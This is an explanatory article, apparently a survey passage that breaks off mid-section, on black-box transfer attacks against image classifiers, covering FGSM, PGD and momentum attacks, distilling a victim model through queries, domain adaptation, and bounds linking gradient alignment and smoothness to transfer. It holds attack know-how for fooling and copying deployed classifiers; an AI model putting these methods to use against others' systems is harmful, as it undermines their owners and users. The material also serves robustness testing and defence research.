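# Closing the gap between surrogate and victim models in black-box adversarial attacks: knowledge distillation and domain adaptation

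## Surrogate models, victim models and the two borrowed techniques

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, or a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a photograph of a cat might look unchanged to a person but be labelled as a lorry. Anyone with the classifier's weights can compute such an input quickly. An attacker without them can compute it on a different classifier, the surrogate model, and hope that it also fools the one under attack, the victim model. If it does, researchers say that the example transfers.

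How often an adversarial example made on the surrogate also fools the victim depends on how the two models differ and by how much. To deal with this, researchers have borrowed two techniques from other parts of machine learning. Knowledge distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Domain adaptation is a body of methods and theory for making a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind.

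"Very slightly" is usually defined by a cap on the change to any single pixel value, called the perturbation budget and written ε. For colour photographs the common choice is 16/255, which lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this budget in a benchmark of transfer attacks. The cap is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

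An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it return a class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder because only one label counts as success, compared with 999 for an untargeted attack on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues allow 10 optimisation steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Papers also define transfer differently. Wang and colleagues count every misclassification by the victim as a success, whereas Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, call an example transferable only if the surrogate and victim give it the same wrong class.

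### Attacking a model whose gradients are known

Training lowers a model's loss J (a measure of how wrong its output is) by adjusting the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, which direction raises it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step in that direction:

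$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the clean picture and y is its true label. The step moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the large effect of such small changes by the number of inputs. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

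The loss of a deep network is not really linear, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for that correction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the procedure from random points within the budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) points out that only this random start separates PGD from the older iterative version of FGSM (I-FGSM), but *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses the name PGD for a variant that starts from the clean picture.

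Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. It ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Any of these points will do for attacking that model, but they may not all work equally well on a victim, and an attacker can't use the surrogate's loss to choose among them.

The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It steps along a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one:

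$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade, and with μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Dong and colleagues argue that a single step "underfits" the surrogate, while plain iteration "overfits" it by climbing into a peak specific to that model. Momentum helps the search past such peaks. In their ImageNet tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, moving from one step to many raised success on the surrogate from 72.3% to 100% but lowered success on the related Inception-v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. Adding momentum kept success on the surrogate at 100% and raised success on Inception-v4 to 48.8%.

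Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are all convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack (untargeted success, %) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

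An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its success on the victim. MI-FGSM almost always succeeds on the surrogate but fails on ViT about six times in seven.

### What the attacker can see of the victim

Attackers differ in their access to the victim model. With no queries, the attacker sends the victim no inputs while preparing the attack. Other attackers can submit inputs and see either the top class (hard-label queries) or the probability of every class (soft-label queries). Soft labels carry far more information because the probabilities shift with almost any change to the input, while a hard label changes only when the input crosses the boundary between two classes.

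An attacker's level of access to the victim model does not determine the method of attack, though the terms used in the literature can suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use soft labels, from decision-based attacks, which use hard labels, and they call an attack transfer-based only if it involves no contact with the victim. But an attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate and then transfer adversarial examples from it to the victim.

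Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained surrogates this way, and the victim's predicted labels alone (hard labels) were enough. Dong and colleagues describe this line of work as needing the victim's full confidences, but this paper did not use them. Contract And Conquer, which distils the victim around one chosen input, has a hard-label and a soft-label version. Its predecessor, *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), also depends on queries.

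Three other methods need no queries. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (Yang, Xiao and Yu, 2022) trains a "dark surrogate" on soft labels, but these come from a teacher model that the attacker already owns. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents the M3D attack, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the DRAP attack.

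### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between models. In one experiment they split the training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves of 30,000 and trained small networks on each. Examples computed on one network fooled a differently shaped network from the same half 26.2% of the time, and an identically shaped network from the other half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar size caused errors of 2.6% and 2.4%, so the examples did transfer, though only weakly between halves. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused errors below 3%. Their method searched for the smallest change that would fool the surrogate. Such a change presumably moves the image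 just across the surrogate's class boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation of transfer. They argued that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact end point, because the perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the victim's gradient and be large enough. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Their evidence was partial. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains much of transfer, but not all of it.

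Papernot and colleagues then tested models other than neural networks, again on MNIST. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples computed on a logistic regression model. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which type of model, including its own, was used to compute them. How well adversarial examples transfer therefore depends on the pair of models.

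Transfer let attackers use every method for known models against unknown ones. It also helped people test robustness, both when they lacked access to a model's weights and when a defence caused "gradient masking". Kurakin and colleagues describe this as a defence making a model's gradients useless without moving its decision boundaries much. Gradient attacks on the model then fail, so it looks robust, but adversarial examples from a surrogate with working gradients can still fool it and show that it is vulnerable.

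Withstanding transferred examples is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the surrogate may have been poor. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the most robust network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred examples but only 46% against the strongest direct attack. This problem partly motivates Contract And Conquer. An attack that provably finds an adversarial example would let a tester show that a model is not robust, whereas a failed heuristic attack does not settle whether it is. Awad and colleagues add that testers should check how well a model serves as a surrogate for attacking others. In their experiments, surrogates given adversarial training (training on adversarial examples, the main defence) cut the accuracy of ordinary victims to 26.58% on average, compared with 32.88% for ordinary surrogates.

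### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large model, the teacher, into a small one, the student. They noticed that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative, and that a hard label leaves this information out. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

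The difficulty is that the informative probabilities are so small that they barely affect training. The remedy is a temperature T, which divides the model's raw scores z before they become probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p^{S}(1)\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{V}(T)\,\Vert\, p^{S}(T)\big)$$

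The superscripts V and S mark the teacher and student (the victim and surrogate, when the attacker distils the victim), and λ sets the balance between the two terms. CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The factor T² compensates for gradients shrinking at high temperature. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too. Both versions train the student identically, because they differ only by a quantity that doesn't depend on the student.

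*Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a teacher assigns three classes the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, which become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at temperature 3. A student that matches the teacher exactly and one that swaps the two smaller probabilities both have a cross-entropy of 0.05 with the correct label, so training on hard labels does not distinguish them. For the second student, the divergence term is 0.04 at temperature 1 and 0.34 at temperature 3 with the factor T², about eight times as much. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that very high temperatures push every output towards a uniform distribution, while temperatures near zero leave only the top class.

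An attacker with soft-label access can apply the temperature by raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With hard labels, the attacker has no probabilities to soften, so distillation becomes ordinary training on the victim's labels.

Soft labels may also help an attack by indicating where the borders between classes lie, which an attacker needs to know. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that when a teacher gives several classes high probability, the input may lie near the border between them. Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from soft labels. On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146, but the same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. When they removed every 3 from the student's training data, it still recognised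 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after one correction to its bias for that class. However, these results are for clean digits, and a student can copy labels well without having gradients that point the same way as the teacher's.

### Domain adaptation and the shift from data to models

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples of the problem that domain adaptation addresses. One may have plenty of labelled synthetic images but want a classifier for real photographs, or have labelled film reviews but want a classifier for book reviews. The labelled data form the source domain, and the data of interest form the target domain, which often has no labels. A classifier trained on the source will do well on the target if the two domains are similar enough. More precisely, theory bounds the target error by the sum of the source error,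 a distance between the domains and a few smaller terms.

One practical way to estimate the distance between domains is to train a second classifier to tell source items from target items. If it does no better than chance, the domains are close as measured by that kind of classifier. Ganin and colleagues built this test into training. Their network learns internal features that predict the label but make it as hard as possible for the domain classifier to tell source from target.

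In that theory, a classifier must work on data whose distribution has shifted. A transfer attack reverses the roles, because the adversarial example is fitted to the surrogate and must then work on an unfamiliar victim. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT victim trained on the same dataset. The architecture and training differ, and Zheng and colleagues treat this as a shift between distributions of models. Zhao and colleagues similarly take a measure of disagreement between classifiers from domain adaptation and apply it to the surrogate and victim.

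The data can also shift, for example when an attacker has no images of the kind the victim was trained on. Some work on "cross-domain" attacks addresses this case. In practice, both shifts may occur together.

The analogy with domain adaptation is imperfect because a learner there usually has unlabelled samples from the target domain, while an attacker without queries has no samples of the victim's behaviour. The attacker must therefore assume something about the victim. Zhao and colleagues assume that it belongs to the set of classifiers that perform well on the task, which seems reasonable for an ordinary ImageNet model but less so for a victim with an unusual defence.

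### Three aims that look alike

Papers in this area often describe their goal as narrowing the gap between surrogate and victim models, but that description covers at least three different goals.

Some methods make the surrogate resemble the victim. *Model Mimic Attack* describes its student as a "functional copy" of the victim, while Contract And Conquer requires resemblance only near one input. Resemblance is the only aim that literally closes the gap between the two models, but methods can pursue it directly only if they have the victim's outputs, from queries or some other source.

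Other methods try to make the surrogate resemble models in general, assuming that an unknown victim will share whatever most models have in common. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier method that distils several teachers into one surrogate for this reason. Their own dark surrogate learns from any pretrained model for the same task, and they attribute its success to soft labels, which let it learn the features of every class in a picture instead of only one, as with hard labels. As evidence, they show that a single teacher helps, even one with the same architecture as the surrogate. Blending many teachers cannot explain that result.

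The remaining approach makes the adversarial example insensitive to the difference between the models, without reducing that difference. Zhao and colleagues train two surrogates to disagree as much as possible on the adversarial examples, while a generator network learns to produce examples that fool both. Zheng and colleagues look for examples that keep working under small further changes, across a deliberately varied set of surrogates. Momentum also fits this approach because it changes the search, not the surrogate.

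A method can combine these aims, as Contract And Conquer does by distilling the victim and then attacking the copy with MI-FGSM. The attack success rate may rise whichever aim a method achieves, so it is not enough alone to tell them apart. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which surrogate and victim give the same label, is more direct evidence of whether the surrogate has become a copy. A method like M3D could succeed without raising fidelity, because it trains its two surrogates to disagree.

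## How the gap is measured: gradients, smoothness and agreement

Fidelity compares the two models' labels, but an attack follows the surrogate's gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a measure that compares the models' gradients.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

The derivation is simplest when the budget ε caps the overall length of the change (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value. Write g_S for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean picture and g_V for the gradient of the victim's loss. If the surrogate's loss is nearly linear within the budget, the change that raises it most has length ε and points along g_S:

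$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

If the victim's loss is nearly linear too, the same change raises it by the dot product of the change and the victim's gradient:

$$\Delta J_V \approx \delta\cdot g_V = \varepsilon\cdot\frac{g_S\cdot g_V}{\lVert g_S\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}\cdot\lVert g_V\rVert$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is called the gradient alignment and runs from −1 to 1. The last factor is the size of the victim's gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim is to small changes in its input. An attacker who knew the victim's weights would get a rise of ε‖g_V‖, so the alignment is the share of that rise the attacker gets by using the surrogate's gradient instead.

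Suppose a picture has only two pixel values and the victim's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A direct attack would raise the victim's loss by 5ε. Three possible surrogates do the following:

| Surrogate's gradient | Gradient alignment | Rise in the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3ε |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8ε |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, because only its direction enters the formula.

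Most image attacks use the per-pixel cap, which changes the formula slightly. The best change is now the FGSM step, and the victim's loss rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of its own gradient entries, each added where its sign matches the surrogate's and subtracted where it differs. The surrogate with gradient (4, 3) matches both signs and achieves the maximum, 7ε. The one with gradient (−4, 3) gains 4ε from one pixel value and loses 3ε from the other, which leaves ε. The cosine is still a reasonable summary under this cap, but it no longer gives the exact share of the maximum increase.

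A rise in loss also doesn't always cause an error, since a confident victim's label may change only after a large rise. Testers can therefore use alignment to rank surrogates against one victim, but they can't predict an attack success rate from it without knowing the size of the victim's gradient. Demontis and colleagues call it a relative measure for this reason. Computing alignment requires the victim's gradient, which a black-box attacker can't see, but a tester who holds both models can compute it without running an attack.

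### Simple surrogates and sensitive victims

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor that the formula leaves out, which is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[J_S(x)^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_D[J_S(x)]\big)^2$$

The averages are over training sets D. If this variance is large, the peaks of the surrogate's loss move each time it is retrained, and a peak the attack finds is probably specific to that surrogate. Dong and colleagues had described iterative attacks as overfitting the surrogate, and the variance measures how much there is to overfit.

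To test the three factors, the researchers trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the victim on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the victim. The classifiers were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Each had a flexible version and a regularised version, which used a penalty or a size limit to avoid fitting the training data too closely.

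Attacks computed on the regularised surrogates fooled other models more often, on average, than attacks computed on the flexible ones. This held in all ten repetitions for each of the five types that have gradients (binomial test, p < 0.01). The flexible version of each of these types also had larger gradients and made more errors when attacked directly, again with p < 0.01. An attack should therefore transfer best from a regularised surrogate to a flexible victim. Training the surrogates on a fifth of their data made little difference.

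As the formula predicts, alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the victim's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. The main results also held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or legitimate, with p-values of at most 0.02.

Random forests have no gradient, so neither alignment nor gradient size applies to them as victims. On the digits, small changes computed on other models fooled them easily. One tree labelled a digit by whether one pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028. A change to nearly every pixel is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. On DREBIN, the attack could alter only a few features, and the forests were much harder to fool.

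These were small models on two-class problems. The comparison of flexible with regularised models is valid only within one type of classifier, so it does not show whether a ResNet or a vision transformer makes the better surrogate. The direct attack is the best attack only if the loss is linear. In separate tests of poisoning, where the attacker tampers with training data instead of inputs, attacks computed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than attacks computed on the victim. The researchers attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead the search past poor local maxima in the victim's loss.

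### Why agreement on data is not enough

Training a surrogate to reproduce the victim's labels does not necessarily align their gradients. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and every input in the data has x₂ = 0. The victim's score is x₁ + 3x₂, the surrogate's is x₁ − 3x₂, and each model predicts the positive class when its score is above zero. On the data both scores equal x₁, so fidelity is 100% and even the soft labels are identical, but the gradients of the scores are (1, 3) for the victim and (1, −3) for the surrogate.

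The gradient of the victim's score is (1, 3) and that of the surrogate's is (1, −3), so their alignment is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. To push a positive example towards the negative class, the attack on the surrogate moves it a distance ε in the direction (−1, 3). This lowers the surrogate's score by about 3.2ε but raises the victim's by about 2.5ε, which increases the victim's confidence in the correct class.

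More queries on the line would not help this attacker, because the surrogate already fits every answer perfectly. A single query off the line would expose the difference, since at (0, 1) the victim's score is 3 and the surrogate's is −3. Real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, though not an exact line, and the surrogate and victim probably differ in a similar way in directions along which the pictures do not vary.

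Two models' gradients can also align when their labels often disagree. A surrogate with the score x₁ + 3x₂ + 100 has the same gradient as the victim everywhere, but it labels nearly all ordinary inputs as positive. Its fidelity could be 50%, and a step along its gradient would still be the best possible step against the victim.

Agreement on clean data does guarantee transfer under the strong condition that the attack barely changes the distribution of inputs. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models so that attacks do not transfer among them, proves this. Let r be the higher of the two models' error rates on clean data. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The models then disagree on an attacked input with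 probability at most 2r + ρ. With r at 5% and ρ at 10%, they would disagree at most 20% of the time.

In the two-coordinate example, the attack moves every input off the line that contains all the clean data, so ρ is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Total variation does not measure how far inputs move, so even an invisible change can give ρ = 1 if it produces images that never occur in the clean distribution.

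### Smoothness and the bounds on transfer

The first-order formula assumes that gradients hardly change within the budget. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved:

$$\lVert\nabla J(x_1)-\nabla J(x_2)\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

For a linear function, β is zero. Over a change of length ε, the linear estimate of the loss can be wrong by as much as βε²/2, so when β is large, low gradient alignment at the clean image gives little protection. *TRS* points out that the class boundaries of two models can be arbitrarily close even when the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere.

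The paper proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability of transfer. For a targeted attack it counts transfer only if both models classify the clean picture correctly and both give the attacked picture the chosen class t. The bounds use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Budget for the overall length of the change |
| φ | Highest probability that the attack fails on the surrogate |
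| η_S, η_V | Error rates of surrogate and victim on clean data |
| ξ_S, ξ_V | Average losses of surrogate and victim on clean data |
| s_min, s_max | Lowest and highest gradient alignment over all inputs and labels |
| β | Smoothness constant that holds for both models |
| B | Upper limit on the length of either model's gradient |
| ℓ_min | Lowest loss that either model has for class t on any clean picture |

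The lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\varphi) - (\eta_S+\eta_V) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\varphi)+c_S(1-\varphi)}{c_V+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varphi)}{c_V+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2s_{\min}}$$

with

$$c_S=\max_x\frac{\min_y J_S(x+\delta,y)-J_S(x,t)+\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla J_S(x,t)\rVert},\qquad c_V=\min_x\frac{\min_y J_V(x+\delta,y)-J_V(x,t)-\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla J_V(x,t)\rVert}$$

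Here δ is the change the attack makes to the picture x, and y runs over all classes. Apart from the β term, each numerator is the negative of the amount by which the loss for class t must fall before the model predicts t. Dividing by the gradient's length turns that amount into a distance. Roughly, −c_S is the smallest change any picture needs before the surrogate predicts t, and −c_V is the largest change any picture needs before the victim does.

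Higher alignment raises the bound, as one would expect, but the bound is rarely informative. Take the most favourable case, in which the attack never fails on the surrogate and neither model makes errors on clean data. The bound then becomes

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{c_V-c_S-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2s_{\min}}}{c_V+\varepsilon}$$

The proof needs a positive denominator, and the result exceeds zero only if c_V is greater than c_S + ε√(2 − 2s_min). This means that the image hardest to attack on the victim must need a smaller perturbation than the image easiest to attack on the surrogate. Two identical models can never meet that condition, although every successful attack on one transfers to the other. *TRS* summarises the bound as C − k√(1 − s_min) with positive constants C and k, but C is positive here only if c_V exceeds c_S. The bound shows the direction in which alignment and smoothness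 affect transfer, but it will rarely give a usable number.

The upper bound rests on a geometric fact. A single direction cannot line up well with two gradients that point far apart, because it must differ from one of them by at least half the angle between them. The cosine of that half-angle appears in the denominator:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_S+\xi_V}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+s_{\max}}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

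The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, and it is below 1 only if the denominator exceeds the sum of the two clean losses. Suppose each clean loss is 0.05, ℓ_min is 4, B is 2, ε is 0.5 and β is 1. The bound is then 5.7% for models with identical gradients and 4.9% for models whose gradients never have a positive cosine similarity, so gradient alignment barely changes it in this example. Raising β to 10 makes the denominator negative in both cases, so the bound no longer holds.

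A limit of 5.7% is possible for identical models because, under these assumptions, so small a budget rarely lets the attack succeed even on the surrogate. When the attack is strong, the upper bound for identical models is uninformative. Untargeted attacks have bounds of the same form, with every wrong class in place of t.

An experiment in the same paper supports the role of smoothness. It compared a group of models trained with a penalty on alignment alone to a group trained with an added penalty on large gradients around each training image, a practical substitute for limiting β. Under a direct PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 0.01, the first group kept 0.0% accuracy and the second kept 50.5%. But small gradients also make each model harder to fool on its own, so the difference does not come from reduced transfer alone.

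Demontis and colleagues found that smoother surrogates transfer better, which may seem to conflict with this, but the effect of smoothness depends on how well the models' gradients align. Smoothness makes the gradient at the clean image a reliable guide to the whole neighbourhood. This helps the attacker when the surrogate is an ordinary regularised model, since these tend to be well aligned with other models, but it helps the defender when training has forced the gradients apart.

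### The link with transfer learning

Transfer learning reuses a trained model for a new task, often by freezing it and training only a new final layer. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether models that transfer well to each other's tasks also share adversarial examples.

They measure the transfer of attacks from model 1 to model 2 by comparing two changes to the same picture, δ₁ computed on model 1 and δ₂ computed on model 2:

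$$\tau_1=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{d\big(f_2(x),\,f_2(x+\delta_1)\big)}{d\big(f_2(x),\,f_2(x+\delta_2)\big)}\right]$$

Here f₂ is model 2's output and d measures how far that output moves. For small changes and models with a single output, τ₁ is the average absolute value of the alignment between the two models' output gradients. The sign drops out, so the two-coordinate example scores 0.8 even though the attack pushes the victim the wrong way. Ignoring the sign makes sense for transfer learning, where a new final layer can flip an output, but an attacker can't add a layer to the victim.

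τ₂ measures whether the directions of the two models' output changes vary together from one image to the next. Liang and colleagues show why τ₁ alone is not enough by comparing x² with sgn(x)·x², where sgn(x) is the sign of x and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input change that most alters one function also most alters the other, so τ₁ is 1. But the second function is negative for negative x, and no rescaling or shift brings it close to x². The best fit is the constant 1/3. This mismatch shows up in τ₂, which is 0. Between 0 and 2 the functions are identical, and both measures are 1.

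The theory connects attacks to fine-tuning in three steps. The first is an exact formula for the smallest gradient difference that can remain between two models after applying an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) to one model's outputs. That difference is √(1 − Q) times the overall size of the gradients, where Q lies between 0 and 1 and combines generalised versions of τ₁ and τ₂. These versions cover every direction of change, whereas an attack reveals only the strongest. For two linear models with one output each, Q is the squared alignment, which is 0.64 in the two-coordinate example.

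The next theorem shows that the difference between gradients and the difference between outputs bound each other. It assumes that the difference between the two functions is smooth, and it compares gradients and outputs on slightly different data distributions. The two-coordinate example shows why the distributions must be allowed to differ, because there the outputs differ only once the data move off the line. The bounds are loose, partly because the researchers gave up some tightness for a simpler statement. One bound has a factor of three times the number of input values, or about 450,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The last step substitutes the true answers for the outputs of a reference model trained on the target task, which changes the fine-tuning loss by at most the reference model's error.

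In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned each for STL-10, another dataset of small images. They also computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 and applied them to the five networks.

| Network | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | τ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.30 | 0.346 |
| LeNet | 45.65 | 0.324 |
| AlexNet | 55.09 | 0.337 |
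| ResNet-18 | 76.60 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.92 | 0.614 |

The reported correlation between τ₁ and the fine-tuning loss was −0.51, in the predicted direction. But the ResNets account for nearly all of the pattern, and the adversarial examples also came from a ResNet, so shared architecture could explain much of it.

An attacker needs transfer in the other direction, from the reusable model to the one trained on the target task. To test this, the researchers trained five ResNet-18 networks on different mixtures of animals and vehicles, and a target model on vehicles only. As the mixture came to match the target, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 45.00% to 81.84%, but τ₁ rose only from 0.310 to 0.358. The correlation with fine-tuning loss was −0.06. Among text classifiers, the correlation with the fine-tuned model's confidence was 0.27. How well a model adapts to the victim's task is therefore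 a weak guide to how well it will work as a surrogate.

### Why gradients drift apart during an attack

The alignment in the first-order formula is measured at the clean image, which an iterative attack leaves after its first step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tracked the alignment during I-FGSM attacks on ten surrogate-victim pairs, all with the VGG-19 architecture. After some initial steps, the two models' gradients grew less and less alike. This helps to explain why Dong and colleagues saw transfer fall when they went from one step to many.

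To find the source of the drift, they split the network into lower layers h and upper layers and wrote the gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_x J=\nabla_x h\cdot\Big(W_1\prod_i D_i W_{i+1}\Big)\cdot(p-y)$$

The matrices W hold the weights of the upper layers. Each D is a mask with 1 for each active unit in a layer and 0 for each inactive unit, which passes no gradient. The last factor is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

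The attack changes p much faster on the surrogate than on the victim. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and both models start with the same probabilities, so that p − y is identical. After some steps, the surrogate might give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, while the victim gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The cosine between the two p − y vectors is then only 0.60, because the surrogate's gradient depends almost entirely on the first two classes, while the victim's depends mostly on the first and third.

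Li and colleagues tested each factor by inserting the victim's version into the surrogate's gradient. This requires access to the victim's internals, so it can serve as a diagnosis but not as a usable attack. Either replacement raised success on the victim considerably. Replacing p − y helped more in the early steps, and replacing the masks helped slightly more at the end. They suggest a vicious circle in which different predictions produce different gradients, and steps along the surrogate's gradient then pull the predictions further apart. They did not examine the lower layers, because they assumed these are similar across models. This assumption is plausible for ten pairs with one architecture but less so for a convolutional surrogate and a transformer victim.

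Their remedy is to compute the gradient as if the attack had made less progress. Before the upper layers process the attacked picture, the method shrinks the change in the hidden features by a factor γ:

$$\tilde h = h(x)+\frac{1}{\gamma}\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big)$$

The surrogate's predictions then stay less wrong and probably closer to the victim's. On the VGG-19 pairs, the method improved alignment, especially after the first 20 steps, and raised the success rate by 4.00 percentage points at step 100. Because the method changes the point at which the upper layers compute their gradient, this result is better evidence that drift harms transfer than the fall in alignment is on its own.

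The gains on ImageNet were larger. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a per-pixel budget of 8/255, average success over 13 victims rose from 22.36% with I-FGSM to 57.06% with the proposed method. Some of that increase may come from the random noise that the proposed method adds to the image at every step. The attack fooled a second ResNet-50 83.96% of the time but a ViT only 20.42%, so most of the gap between those two architectures remained.

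## Distilling the victim through its answers

An attacker who can query the victim can distil it into the surrogate, but must choose which images to send. The attacker usually has no access to the victim's training images, and there are too many possible images to try them all.

### Growing a training set from a few pictures

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started from a small seed set, such as 150 handwritten digits, and used only hard labels. In each round, the victim labels the set, the surrogate trains on those labels, and the attacker makes one new picture from each existing one. The new pictures come from the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how each output changes with each pixel value:

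$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\cup\{\,x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{V(x)}(x)) : x\in S_\rho\,\}$$

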